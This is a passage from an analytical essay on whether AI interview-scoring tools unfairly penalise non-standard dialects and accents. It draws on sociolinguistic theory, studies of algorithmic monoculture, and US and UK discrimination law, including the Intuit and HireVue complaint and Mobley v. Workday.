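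The employer would also need roughly 400 employees who speak the standard variety and 400 who speak a vernacular to have an 80% chance of detecting a performance gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the two groups. The five employers in Liff and colleagues' study had between 165 and 292 employees each. Employers could pool their data if they measured performance in the same way.

The matched-answer tests suggested earlier could show, without any performance data, whether the model rewards the speech itself. In the example, the standard version would score 10 points higher every time, which would prove that it does. An employer might reply that standard speech is part of the job. Performance data could show whether people who speak that way do the work any better. The next section takes up the separate question of whether it is fair to prefer them.

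## Is it unfair to score for standard speech?

An employer who takes a point off everyone who says "we was" applies the same rule to every applicant. Markl and McNulty deny that this makes the rule neutral, because people from privileged backgrounds are more likely to have already learned the expected way of speaking. But people also have unequal chances to learn arithmetic, and few would think it unfair to ask a cashier to count. Markl and McNulty therefore need to explain how standard speech differs from arithmetic.

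### Linguistic capital

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1991), in *Language and Symbolic Power*, treated ways of speaking as a kind of wealth. Linguistic capital is command of a language's prestigious variety, which people can exchange for jobs, attention or authority. Almost everyone learns to speak well enough to be understood, but far fewer learn to speak in a way that people in a formal setting will take seriously. Children who hear the standard variety at home start with an advantage and tend to stay in school longer, where they get more practice.

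Bourdieu thought that standard speech is rewarded partly because it is scarce. He called the reward a "profit of distinction" and argued that what it takes to learn the standard does not fully explain it. Fewer people command the standard than would if everyone had the same chance to learn it, and the shortage benefits those who do. When a distinguished expression becomes popular, it starts to sound ordinary, and high-status speakers switch to another.

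People who don't speak the standard usually accept that it is the right way to speak. Bourdieu describes a man in the Béarn region of south-west France who won the most votes in his village but never dreamed of becoming mayor. He explained, in French, that he "didn't know how to speak", meaning French. An applicant who thinks the same way may not complain about a low score, or may not apply at all.

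The people who set the standard need not intend any of this. Lareau and Weininger (2003), in *Cultural capital in educational research*, emphasise the part of Bourdieu's theory about a social class's capacity to impose standards of evaluation that favour it. They write about schools, but in an automated interview the nearest equivalent to imposing such standards is probably writing the rating guide. Psychologists who put "Uses Proper Grammar" in a guide may simply have thought they were describing good communication.

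Bourdieu's theory may fit some places better than others. He drew heavily on France, where the state promoted one official language through one school system. Woolard (2022), in *Bourdieu and the economics of language in Catalonia*, questions how universal the theory is and whether it puts too much weight on schooling. A vendor that sells one scoring model in several countries may be dealing with several standards of speech. For example, a rater in Ohio might misunderstand an Indian graduate who says she "passed out of college", which means "graduated" in Indian English.

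Unequal access to a skill can't by itself make a score unfair, or employers could hardly test anything people learn at school. It helps to ask what an employer would gain if every applicant acquired the skill. More customers would get the right change if all cashiers got better at arithmetic, but orders would go out exactly as before if all warehouse workers switched from "we was" to "we were". Markl and McNulty don't put it this way, but their argument works best as a claim about norms that people have unequal chances to learn and that contribute little to the work.

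### Standard forms from a racialised speaker

Flores and Rosa (2015), in *Undoing Appropriateness*, doubt that teaching everyone the standard would end the unequal treatment. In American schools, they write, many teachers tell students that their home variety is legitimate but not appropriate for the classroom. This advice assumes that listeners will hear the students differently once they change how they speak. Flores and Rosa argue that listeners often still hear deficient English from students of colour, however closely the students follow the standard. They call the beliefs behind this perception "raciolinguistic ideologies".

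They focus on the listener rather than the speaker. Their "white listening subject" is a habit of perception, so a listener who isn't white can have it too. A later essay, *Rethinking Language Barriers & Social Justice from a Raciolinguistic Perspective* (Rosa and Flores, 2023), contrasts the admiring headlines about Princess Charlotte's Spanish with the treatment of Latino people's Spanish in the United States as a problem to manage.

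If Flores and Rosa are right, an applicant could do everything the rating guide asks and still get a low rating from someone watching the video. This is an argument for scoring transcripts, because a text-only model can pick up a viewer's prejudice only through the words. An applicant who uses standard forms might get more credit from the model than from a human interviewer, though a recruiter who watches the recording afterwards could still take that credit away.

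Flores and Rosa suggest that changing one's speech might do very little to change how listeners perceive it, but it seems to have a large effect on language models' judgements. The 19 models that Törnberg tested were much less likely to call African American English professional, but slightly favoured people with Black-sounding names. Human listeners may well react differently, and a name is a weaker cue than a face. Still, prejudice against a dialect needs a different remedy from prejudice against the speaker. Removing a grammar penalty would help an applicant who says "we was", but not one who says "we were" to a rater who hears a mistake anyway.

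### The case for scoring speech

Defenders of a speech norm can argue that strangers need a common way of talking. Bourdieu himself accepts that a standardised language works between people who know nothing about each other and share no situation. An employer can want one without thinking it superior, just as drivers can keep to the left without thinking that side better. In some jobs, a misunderstanding can also injure someone.

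This is a good reason to check whether people understand an applicant. "We was two people short, so I done the labels myself" would pass that check. Defenders might reply that checking takes time and money, while software can score grammar in seconds, so grammar could be a cheap substitute. That would be reasonable if standard grammar reliably predicted being understood at work, but we can't tell from Liff and colleagues' results whether it does. The substitute's errors would also affect the same people every time, which is harder to excuse than errors that could affect anyone.

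Every selection method applies some norm, because choosing between applicants means preferring some answers to others, so critics can't demand a method without one. Markl and McNulty would probably agree. They regard developers' decisions about language as a kind of language policy, and they think that having no policy is also a policy, since it leaves the prestigious varieties dominant. But this means an employer can't justify a particular norm by saying "we treat everyone alike", and has to explain what the norm is for. Defenders can fairly ask the same of the critics, because a method that scores only what people say still favours those who know what interviewers want to hear.

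People can read a written norm and object to it. HireVue published the guide that listed "Uses Proper Grammar", and a later version no longer has that item. Nobody can edit an interviewer's unwritten preferences this way. Critics can reply that the replacement item is vaguer, and that a model may retain a preference after the guide has dropped it. Defenders can still point to a real advantage of software, which is that a researcher can give a model the same answer in two language varieties a thousand times, whereas an interviewer would notice the repetition. Applicants benefit from this only if somebody runs the test and acts on the result.

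Defenders can also point out that recruiters show accent bias and score inconsistently. An employer with 5,000 applicants may not realistically be able to give each one a careful structured interview. If the alternative is a recruiter skimming applications, even a flawed automated scorer could be an improvement.

It may well be, but this is an argument for structured scoring and doesn't justify every item in the score. The employer could keep the software and remove the grammar penalty. Defenders would need to name a job and show that the penalty itself improves hiring for it.

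### A call-centre agent, a warehouse worker and a software engineer

A call-centre agent has to work out what a customer wants, explain what will happen next, and notice when the customer hasn't followed. One applicant might say, "Your refund don't show yet, but you'll have it by Friday." Another might say, "The reimbursement has been initiated and is awaiting reconciliation." The second would score higher on grammar, but the first would help most customers more. The employer would learn more from a short role-play in which listeners write down what the applicant told them. If the job is on the phone, the listeners should hear the applicant speak, because a transcript can't show whether callers will understand an accent.

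Some customers will react badly to an agent they understand perfectly well. Rosa and Flores discuss a 2021 CNN report on software that changes call-centre workers' accents as they speak, so that someone in the Philippines could sound "more like someone from Kansas". They object that such tools treat discrimination as a fault in the speaker and do nothing about its causes. An employer could reply that it can't reform its customers and will lose business if it ignores their preferences. The loss may be real, but a grammar or accent penalty shifts it to the applicant. An employer that gives this reason should at least check that the loss exists, and admit that it is scoring for customers' preferences rather than clear speech.

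Much of the important speech in a warehouse is short, such as a location, a quantity or a warning about a forklift. Workers may have different first languages, and the building may be noisy. They need to understand instructions and speak up when something is wrong. A grammar score for a two-minute monologue measures neither ability. It could even count against an applicant who said "I be checking the orders before they go out", although the employer wants someone who regularly checks orders. The employer could instead play a spoken instruction and see whether the applicant chooses the right box.

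The case for a grammar test is strongest for software engineers, though mainly for their writing. Engineers write documentation that strangers may read years later, and a misplaced "not" could cause an expensive mistake. They also have to explain problems to colleagues who may be on another continent. But an engineer who says "I fix bug in payment service, it was charging twice" has explained the problem, and the missing articles hardly make it more difficult to understand. Precision matters more, and a hedge can add to it, as "mainly" did in the answer about Big-O notation. An employer could ask applicants to describe a bug in writing, then see whether another engineer can reproduce it from the description.

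The three jobs require different kinds of communication, so a vendor that uses one Communication model for all of them will find it hard to claim that each part of the score reflects the work. The claim is weakest for the warehouse job, where applicants may also be less likely to have had the schooling that the score rewards.

### One norm at many employers

An applicant may lose one job because an interviewer dislikes plain speech. If forty employers use a model that scores plain speech lower, the applicant could lose all forty. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe this as the most prominent objection to "algorithmic monoculture", the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of one kind. They associate it with the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, including Deborah Hellman. Creel and Hellman think the exclusion is a moral problem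 even if the people shut out don't belong to any recognised social group. Shutting someone out of a whole field of work needs a justification, and a criterion unrelated to the work can't provide one.

The objection therefore doesn't depend on group averages. If every employer used the model and cutoff from the earlier 120-applicant example, the vernacular speakers with a skill of 60 would be rejected everywhere, even though the two racial groups would still have equal results.

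Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this effect in the Pymetrics data that Fortune reported on. Pymetrics software screened about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, rejection by one company barely predicted rejection by another.

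Some of the 4% may have been poor candidates, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the scores predicted job performance. But when they reran the models as if everyone had applied for every position, every applicant received at least one positive recommendation. Applicants would still have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

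Pymetrics scored applicants on online games, kept their results for 330 days and reused them. Interview applicants normally record new answers for each employer, but this extra chance may not help them much. In Liff and colleagues' data, the Communication scores from two interviews with the same person correlated at .82. If scores follow a bell curve and two employers each reject the lower half on that score alone, the second would also reject about 81% of the applicants the first rejected, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. Much of that consistency could reflect real ability, but a stable penalty for dialect would produce the same pattern.

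Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without work, because the number of jobs stays the same. In their example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. If the firms share one ranking, a given candidate comes last and gets no job in 2 of the 6 possible orders. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is one in three either way.

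This shows that critics shouldn't blame monoculture for unemployment. But the example treats every ranking as equally likely, whereas a speech penalty repeatedly lowers the same people's rankings. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result depends on such assumptions. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, employers who all use the same one are certain to shut a group out, while employers who use different ones might leave everyone a chance of being hired.

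A mixture of algorithms helps only if they have different biases, and with speech they may not. Bourdieu thought people's recognition of the standard was much more uniform than their knowledge of it. Forty interviewers who have never met could all mark down "we was", and so could forty models trained on ratings from people like them. Breaking up a dominant vendor might therefore help vernacular speakers less than one would hope. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. This seems right for a speech norm, since correcting one model could change the result at forty employers. It is also a reason to worry about who can inspect that model, since Bommasani and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms in May 2023.

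### Pressure on how applicants present themselves

An automated scorer can change how applicants present themselves before it scores anyone, because they try to guess what it rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports experiments on this with 13,342 participants in total. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor described their approach as more analytical than those who expected a human one (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). This seems to be because they believed that AI assessors give weight to analysis. In another experiment, people who expected an AI assessor also described themselves as more analytical than people who faced no assessment.

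The researchers found a similar difference among 278 freelancers applying for a real job as an event planner, though they couldn't guarantee random assignment there. All these results come from people's descriptions of themselves, so they don't show that applicants change their grammar or accent for a machine, though people who adjust their personality probably adjust their speech too. According to Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), candidates also played down empathy and creativity, which an employer might well want in an event planner. They may also have presented a more uniform version of themselves.

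Performing in an interview takes more effort for some people than for others. Defenders can say that everyone does it, that people wear clothes they would never wear at home, and that many switch between language varieties every day without feeling that they have betrayed anyone. But applicants who have to watch their verbs, or listen for creak in their voice, have less attention left for the question. Bourdieu also noticed that people who are anxious to speak correctly tend to overcorrect. An applicant who has learned to avoid "me and him" may wrongly say "between him and I".

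A recorded interview adds a further problem, because applicants can't see how the interviewer reacts to their answers. In a live conversation, an applicant who sees a puzzled look can correct the interviewer's impression by saying, "What I mean is that I do this every day." After a one-way recording, rejected applicants learn only that they were rejected, if they learn anything. People have an interest in explaining themselves to those who judge them, even when the judgement is accurate. An AI interviewer that asks follow-up questions could restore some of this exchange, if its questions show what it has misunderstood.

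When applicants don't know what scoring software measures, other people sell them guesses. For *Automated hiring platforms as mythmaking machines and their symbolic economy*, Grenier and Chartier-Edwards (2024) collected 139 Reddit posts and 16 YouTube videos about HireVue in February 2023. Applicants traded theories about how to beat the software. Most of the self-described experts in the videos played on the fear of facial analysis, which HireVue had dropped about three years earlier, and some sold coaching. The posts don't show how the typical applicant feels, because nearly all came from a forum for complaints about recruiters, but they do show how hard it is to find out what the software measures. Even Grenier and Chartier-Edwards write that HireVue kept its voice analysis, although the company says it had dropped that too.

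### Changing what the score rewards

The easiest change is to remove grammar from the rating guide for spoken answers. The vendor would also need new ratings, because a model trained on the old ones would still reproduce the old preference. Any replacement item would need careful wording, since raters could still end up scoring grammar under an item about "accepted communication styles".

Scoring only the content goes further. Raters would look for facts, such as what went wrong, what the applicant did and how it turned out, and ignore how the applicant worded them. This is harder with software, because embeddings mix meaning with style and telling language models to ignore hedging had little effect. A vendor could have software turn each answer into brief notes and then score the notes. But if the software misread a dialect form, the notes would lose content as well as style, so someone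 would have to check them against the recordings.

Content-only scoring also has a drawback, because it ignores how well people explain things. For a trainer or a call-centre agent, it would make more sense to test this skill directly, with listeners, than to leave it out.

Markl and McNulty want developers to build language technology with the meaningful cooperation of the communities that speak the language. Smith and colleagues also recommend giving communities more agency, control and ownership. In interview scoring, this could mean that speakers of African American English help write the scoring guide, rate some of the answers, and explain the variety's grammar to the other raters. Liff and colleagues' study seems to have had no Black raters, and a vendor in that position would probably learn from these speakers.

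Hiring a few raters from each community would not be enough to make scoring fair, because people can hold a low opinion of their own variety. Bourdieu mentions immigrants who judged non-standard accents, including their own, especially harshly. Smith and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English. That preference might reflect a belief in the standard, or a reasonable dislike of hearing a machine imitate them, and it is weak evidence of how they would want an employer to score their own speech. Community members would also need the power to change the guide. Vendors would have to decide which varieties to include, too. Smith and colleagues warn that national AI projects can challenge the dominance of English and still rank the varieties within a country. For instance, a vendor that started accepting educated Indian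 English could leave less educated Indian applicants no better off.

Publishing the norm would put some of the coaches out of business. Employers may worry that applicants would then rehearse the right answers, and Goergen and colleagues' results suggest that people adapt to what they think an assessor wants. This matters more if the published criterion is proper grammar, because applicants with money will buy grammar lessons that don't benefit the warehouse. If applicants are instead scored on saying what went wrong and what they did about it, they can practise for free, and the employer gets fuller answers.

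The published guide should include sample answers, since a phrase like "clear and concise" means little without them. At least one full-mark answer could be in a non-standard variety. Applicants would then know they don't have to disguise how they talk, and raters could point to that answer when a colleague wants to take a point off for "we was".

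## Discrimination law, accent and automated scores

A hiring score can be unfair but legal, because US employers may reject an applicant for a foolish reason, or for none, unless a statute forbids it. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (the country a person or their ancestors came from). Title VII does not list accent, so an applicant who loses a job because of how they speak must connect their speech to a listed trait, usually national origin and sometimes race.

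### When an employer may count an accent

The best-known accent case began in 1981, when Manuel Fragante, who had moved to Hawaii from the Philippines, took a civil service exam to become a clerk at Honolulu's motor vehicle licensing office. He came first out of 721 people. The clerks dealt with 200 to 300 people a day, many of them impatient, at a counter and by phone. Two employees of the office interviewed Fragante for ten or fifteen minutes and rated him on speech, appearance and other qualities. Both noted a strong Filipino accent and thought the public would have trouble understanding him. He dropped to third place, and the office hired two other people.

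In *Fragante v. Honolulu* (1989), a federal appeals court ruled for the city. It held that an employer may count an accent against someone only when it "interferes materially with job performance". The judges recognized that employers could easily use "communication skills" as an excuse for prejudice, and they told trial courts to take "a very searching look" at such claims. But they accepted the interviewers' opinion without much scrutiny, although nobody had tested Fragante at the counter or on the phone.

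Employers don't always win these cases. In *Carino v. University of Oklahoma* (1984), another appeals court ruled for a Filipino dental laboratory supervisor whom the university had demoted, finding that his accent did not stop him doing the work. In 1993, Washington State's supreme court also ruled for Phanna Xieng, a Cambodian-born employee whose bank had refused to promote him. Both men could point to work they had already done for their employers. Fragante had only an exam result and a short interview, which is roughly the position of anyone an automated interview screens out.

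The law professor Mari Matsuda criticised the Fragante ruling in a 1991 article, *Voices of America*. She read the trial transcript and found that Fragante's grammar was closer to standard English than that of the lawyers or the judge. Her main complaint was that courts announce a strict rule and then defer to the employer whenever a job involves talking. She proposed four questions for them to ask instead:

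1. How much communication does the job need?
2. Did the employer evaluate the candidate's speech fairly?
3. Can the relevant listeners, leaving out prejudiced ones, understand the candidate well enough?
4. If there is some difficulty, what reasonable adjustments would solve it?

The third question is the hardest to apply. Honolulu's clerks had to serve whoever walked in, including people who disliked Filipinos. A linguist testified that some listeners in Hawaii might "turn off" when they heard a Filipino accent. The appeals court found that the city had not taken such reactions into account, and so avoided deciding whether an employer may. An employer could fairly say that it can't choose its public, but the rule protects very little if a prejudiced customer's refusal to listen counts as poor communication by the clerk.

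Matsuda's questions work well for automated scores, even though she wrote long before they existed. A speech recogniser counts as a relevant listener only if the job consists of talking to machines. A garbled transcript would show that the employer's software could not understand the applicant, but the employer would still need evidence about whether customers or colleagues could. A high word error rate might prompt an employer to check this.

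### Regional speech, class and dialect

Someone from Birmingham, Alabama, who is denied a job because of their accent usually has no claim under federal law. In *Williams v. Frank* (1991), a federal court in Massachusetts said that "Southernness is not a protected trait". Irvine, whose university acquaintances found her southern speech funny, could not have sued an employer for rejecting her because of it. A few local laws go further. Cincinnati, where many families came from the Appalachian mountains, has banned discrimination against people of Appalachian origin since the early 1990s.

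Title VII does not list social class as a protected characteristic either. The vernacular speakers in the earlier 120-applicant example would have no federal claim, because the two racial groups did equally well.

African American English is harder to classify under discrimination law. An employer who rejects someone for "sounding Black" is fairly plainly discriminating by race, but one who objects to "I be checking the orders" can say that the problem is grammar, which people of any race can change. Courts have sometimes accepted this kind of argument. Matsuda describes how James Kahakua, an experienced weather service employee in Hawaii, was passed over for a job reading forecasts on the radio because of his local accent. The trial judge saw no racial or physical reason why he could not have used standard pronunciation. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company could withdraw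 a job offer from a Black woman who refused to cut off her dreadlocks, because Title VII protects traits people can't change, not cultural practices. If a court treated dialect as a cultural practice, an applicant would probably do better to show that the grammar rule excluded many more Black applicants than white ones.

The position in Britain is similar. The Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality and ethnic or national origins, and an appeal tribunal held in *Carozzi v University of Hertfordshire* (2024) that comments about a Brazilian employee's accent could amount to racial harassment. One difference is that British courts also treat the English and the Scots as having different national origins, so an applicant marked down for a Glasgow accent could argue that the reason was being Scottish. An applicant with a Birmingham accent, which the British public ranks last, could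 not make an equivalent argument, and the Act doesn't protect social class. Where a rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, the employer must show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, so a tribunal may ask whether a less discriminatory rule would have worked.

### Proving intent

Fragante claimed disparate treatment, the legal term for intentional discrimination. An applicant who makes this claim has to show that the employer treated them worse because of a protected trait.

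Intentional discrimination is difficult to show in an automated score because a model has no intentions. The applicant would need to show intent by someone who built or used it. An instruction to deduct points for Indian accents would be enough. A scoring criterion such as "Uses Proper Grammar" would not, since it mentions no group and the people who wrote it may have had none in mind. Even proof that a vendor knew about a penalty for a group's speech and left it in place would probably fall short. The Supreme Court requires that decision-makers act at least partly because of the harm to the group, not merely with knowledge of it.

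An applicant might argue instead that the raters were prejudiced and the model reproduced their prejudice. Courts hold employers responsible in some cases where a biased supervisor influences a manager who has no bias. But the applicant would have to trace one decision to the average opinion of 30 raters about thousands of other people, and it isn't clear that a court would accept such an indirect connection.

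### Proving impact

Disparate impact covers rules that treat everyone alike but exclude one group more than another. It comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a North Carolina company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because both requirements excluded Black workers much more often than white workers and neither had much to do with the jobs. It noted that Black people in the state had long received a worse education in segregated schools. *Griggs* is therefore the closest the law comes to Markl and McNulty's argument that a norm can be unfair because people have had unequal chances to learn it, though only where those chances differ by race or a similar characteristic.

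Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion in favor of narrowing the test, sets out its three steps. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

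At the first step, an applicant would need selection rates by race, sex or national origin, and a way to show that the speech score caused the gap, rather than something else such as the earlier résumé screen. They might not have to identify the feature responsible, because the statute lets a court treat a decision process as a single practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. A model with 768 unlabelled numbers fits that description fairly well.

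National origin is a finer category than the ones in most bias tests, which could help an applicant. Suppose an employer advances 50% of its White applicants and has 200 Asian applicants. Of these, 160 speak in ways the software handles well and also advance at 50%, while the other 40 have Vietnamese accents and advance at 25%. In total, 90 of the 200 Asian applicants advance, or 45%. The ratio of that rate to the White rate is 0.9, which looks acceptable, but for the Vietnamese applicants alone the ratio is 0.5. An employer that records only "Asian" would not see this gap, and neither would the applicants unless a court made the employer hand over the recordings.

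At the second step, the employer would probably produce a validation study. The modest correlation that Liff and colleagues found between HireVue's scores and job performance would help its case. The applicant could reply that the statute refers to "the position in question", that a study of call centres is weak evidence about warehouses, and that nobody has shown what the grammar item contributes. At the third step, the obvious alternative is to score the same interview without that item. The applicant would need evidence that the revised score predicted performance just as well, and only the vendor can currently produce it.

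### Screening out disabled applicants

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) in some ways fits speech scores better. It bars employers from using a test that excludes, or is likely to exclude, a disabled applicant or a group of disabled people, unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because the rule covers individuals as well as groups, an applicant doesn't need selection rates for a whole group.

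Suppose a deaf applicant scores 2 and obtains the recording. A person transcribes it accurately, the vendor runs the same model on the new transcript, and the score rises to 4. That would be strong evidence that the assessment screened the applicant out because of how the software transcribed their speech. No comparable check exists for a single applicant's claim of race discrimination.

A separate ADA rule requires employers to choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skills being tested rather than the applicant's impaired hearing or speech. It makes an exception where speech is the skill the test is supposed to measure. HireVue's guide weakens a vendor's case for applying this exception to a score called "Communication". The guide defined communication largely as getting ideas across to other people, and an applicant whose colleagues understand them can do that even if the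 software doesn't recognize their speech. The case would be stronger for a test of pronunciation, though the employer would then have to explain why the job needs one.

Employers must also make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, such as captions or an interview with a person. A claim that an employer failed to do so doesn't depend on the applicant's score.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

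In March 2025 a Deaf woman known as D.K. brought a complaint using nearly all of these theories against HireVue and Intuit, the financial software company she had worked for. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Colorado branch, the legal group Public Justice and a law firm filed it for her with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII (Public Justice, 2025). Such a complaint contains one side's allegations and opens an investigation. Both companies have denied the allegations.

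D.K. is Pawnee, uses American Sign Language, and speaks English with a deaf accent. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* states that she began seasonal work for Intuit in late 2019, answering customers' tax questions, and became a Tax Expert Lead in 2021. In that job she supported a team of about 400 people. She alleges that she received a bonus every year and that her supervisors praised her communication.

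Intuit used software to measure how closely staff followed a script on calls, and D.K. scored lower on this than on her other early performance measures. She and her manager concluded that the software was failing to recognise her words. Intuit allegedly told her that nothing could be done and moved her from phone calls to text chat, although customers had rated her well on the phone. If this is accurate, it is the best evidence in the complaint that speech recognition misjudged her, but it concerns Intuit's own software, not HireVue's.

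In 2023 she told the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The next spring, with her manager's encouragement, she applied to become a Seasonal Manager, and Intuit sent her a HireVue interview. She asked for a human captioner. According to the complaint, Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in the software, but she found no such option when she began. She used her web browser's automatic captions instead, which made more mistakes. The assessment took about three hours and included around a dozen video questions, mostly about managing people.

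Intuit rejected her on August 13, 2024. Six weeks later she received an email with advice on improving her "application and interview approach". It suggested that she give more concise and direct answers, adapt her communication style more flexibly to different audiences, and "practice active listening". In a statement published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, D.K. called the last suggestion ignorant and deeply offensive to a Deaf woman.

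The complaint states only that D.K. "believed" HireVue's automated analysis had produced the email, because of the return address and the generic language. The advice resembles HireVue's old Communication guide, which listed "Delivers Clear & Concise Message" and "Tailors Message to Audience". But careers advisers commonly give similar advice, so the resemblance is weak evidence of the email's source. Whoever wrote it, "active listening" is strange advice after a recorded interview, because D.K. had only the questions to listen to, and she says she could not follow them properly.

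The complaint does not give D.K.'s score. It argues that HireVue's system was "likely" to transcribe her speech badly and therefore to score her lower. As support, it cites research on other speech recognition systems, including a study in which, on average, half the words spoken by deaf and hard of hearing people were transcribed incorrectly. But an average is a poor guide to how well a system will transcribe any one deaf speaker, as the Alexa results showed. The complaint offers even less support for its claim about race. It alleges a disparate impact on non-white applicants "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they expect to find the evidence later, and gives no selection rates.

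Intuit called the allegations meritless and said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, also rejected the complaint and said that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment from HireVue for this job. If he is right, no automated system scored D.K.'s speech, and people at Intuit must have judged her answers. Most of the complaint's argument about HireVue's AI would then no longer apply, but its argument about captions still would, because it depends only on what she requested and received.

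No finding for either side has become public. Federal law forbids the EEOC to publicise charges, so outsiders can't tell from the lack of news whether the agencies are still investigating, have closed the case or have given D.K. permission to sue.

### Whether a vendor can be liable

Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and a software company is not obviously one of these. D.K. argues in the complaint that HireVue is an employment agency, an agent of employers and an "indirect employer" that controls access to jobs. The main test of such arguments is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California.

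Workday sells software for handling job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, accuses it of blocking him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that he could sue Workday as an agent. He alleged that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the intentional discrimination claim, but she let the disparate impact claims proceed.

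The ruling decided only that the theory could proceed if the facts Mobley alleged were true. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against the company. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

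Workday wants to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two motions the company filed on November 10, 2026. In them, Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the decisions. It argues that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

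Workday notes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants get one of those outcomes from most employers, so the comparison would need to include how often each happened to be informative. Workday's more serious point is that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and offered no opinion on what caused the rejections. People with a speech claim would have even more difficulty, since employers know some applicants' ages but hardly ever record their dialects.

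The Workday case won't settle anything about speech, because the disputed features compare résumés and applications with job postings, but it does matter for who can be sued. A company that scores interviews and recommends whom to advance does at least as much of the employer's traditional work as one that ranks résumés. HireVue could argue, as Workday has, that recruiters make the final decision. That defense would be stronger if a client's recruiters watch every interview than if the client automatically rejects everyone in the bottom tier.

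### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The applicants in Mobley's case can expect little federal help in proving their claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC then dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought such cases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026).

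Drawing on an internal memo obtained by Bloomberg Law, Paretti reports in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* that the agency also planned to close almost every charge based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. That plan may not have covered D.K.'s charge, since it also alleges that Intuit may have rejected her because she is Indigenous and Deaf. In June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that rules out lawsuits based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

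The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, gave the legal reasoning in its opinion of June 9, 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's way of applying disparate impact is unconstitutional. The office argued that nearly every hiring method affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will start making decisions by race to even out the results. In its view, disparate impact should be used only to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination.

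The Office of Legal Counsel would therefore change each of the three steps in employers' favor. When filing a lawsuit, applicants would have to offer facts showing that the specific practice caused the gap, usually before they could see the model or its data. Courts would presume that selection procedures are job-related, and an employer would need to show only that a practice was rational or helpful. An applicant's proposed alternative would have to work just as well at no greater cost. Under these rules, a grammar score would almost always be lawful, because an employer could easily think of some way good grammar might help.

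The weakest part of the opinion is its presumption that an employer's practice is job-related. By the opinion's own account, Congress changed the law in 1991 because the Supreme Court had left applicants with the burden of persuasion on business justification. The statute now requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, which is hard to reconcile with presuming that it is. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) describes a similar objection from a group of former EEOC officials. They also complained that the opinion relies heavily on a 2009 concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined, and warned that the opinion would encourage employers to use AI tools without checking that the tools are job-related.

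However, the concern about race-conscious decisions in the opinion is relevant to real scoring systems. HireVue, for example, trains its models with a penalty that pulls groups' average scores together. Under the opinion, even race-neutral actions count as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, so a vendor following that view might conclude that it should remove the penalty. HireVue could reply that the Supreme Court, in the same 2009 case, allowed employers to consider how to make a test fair to all races while they are still designing it. Until a court decides whether a penalty applied during training counts as design, vendors may face legal risk whether they leave racial gaps in their scores or remove them.

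The opinion could still help applicants, because it treats decisions based on customers' racial preferences as intentional race discrimination. An employer that marked down Black applicants' speech because callers disliked it could not defend itself with this administration's reading of the law.

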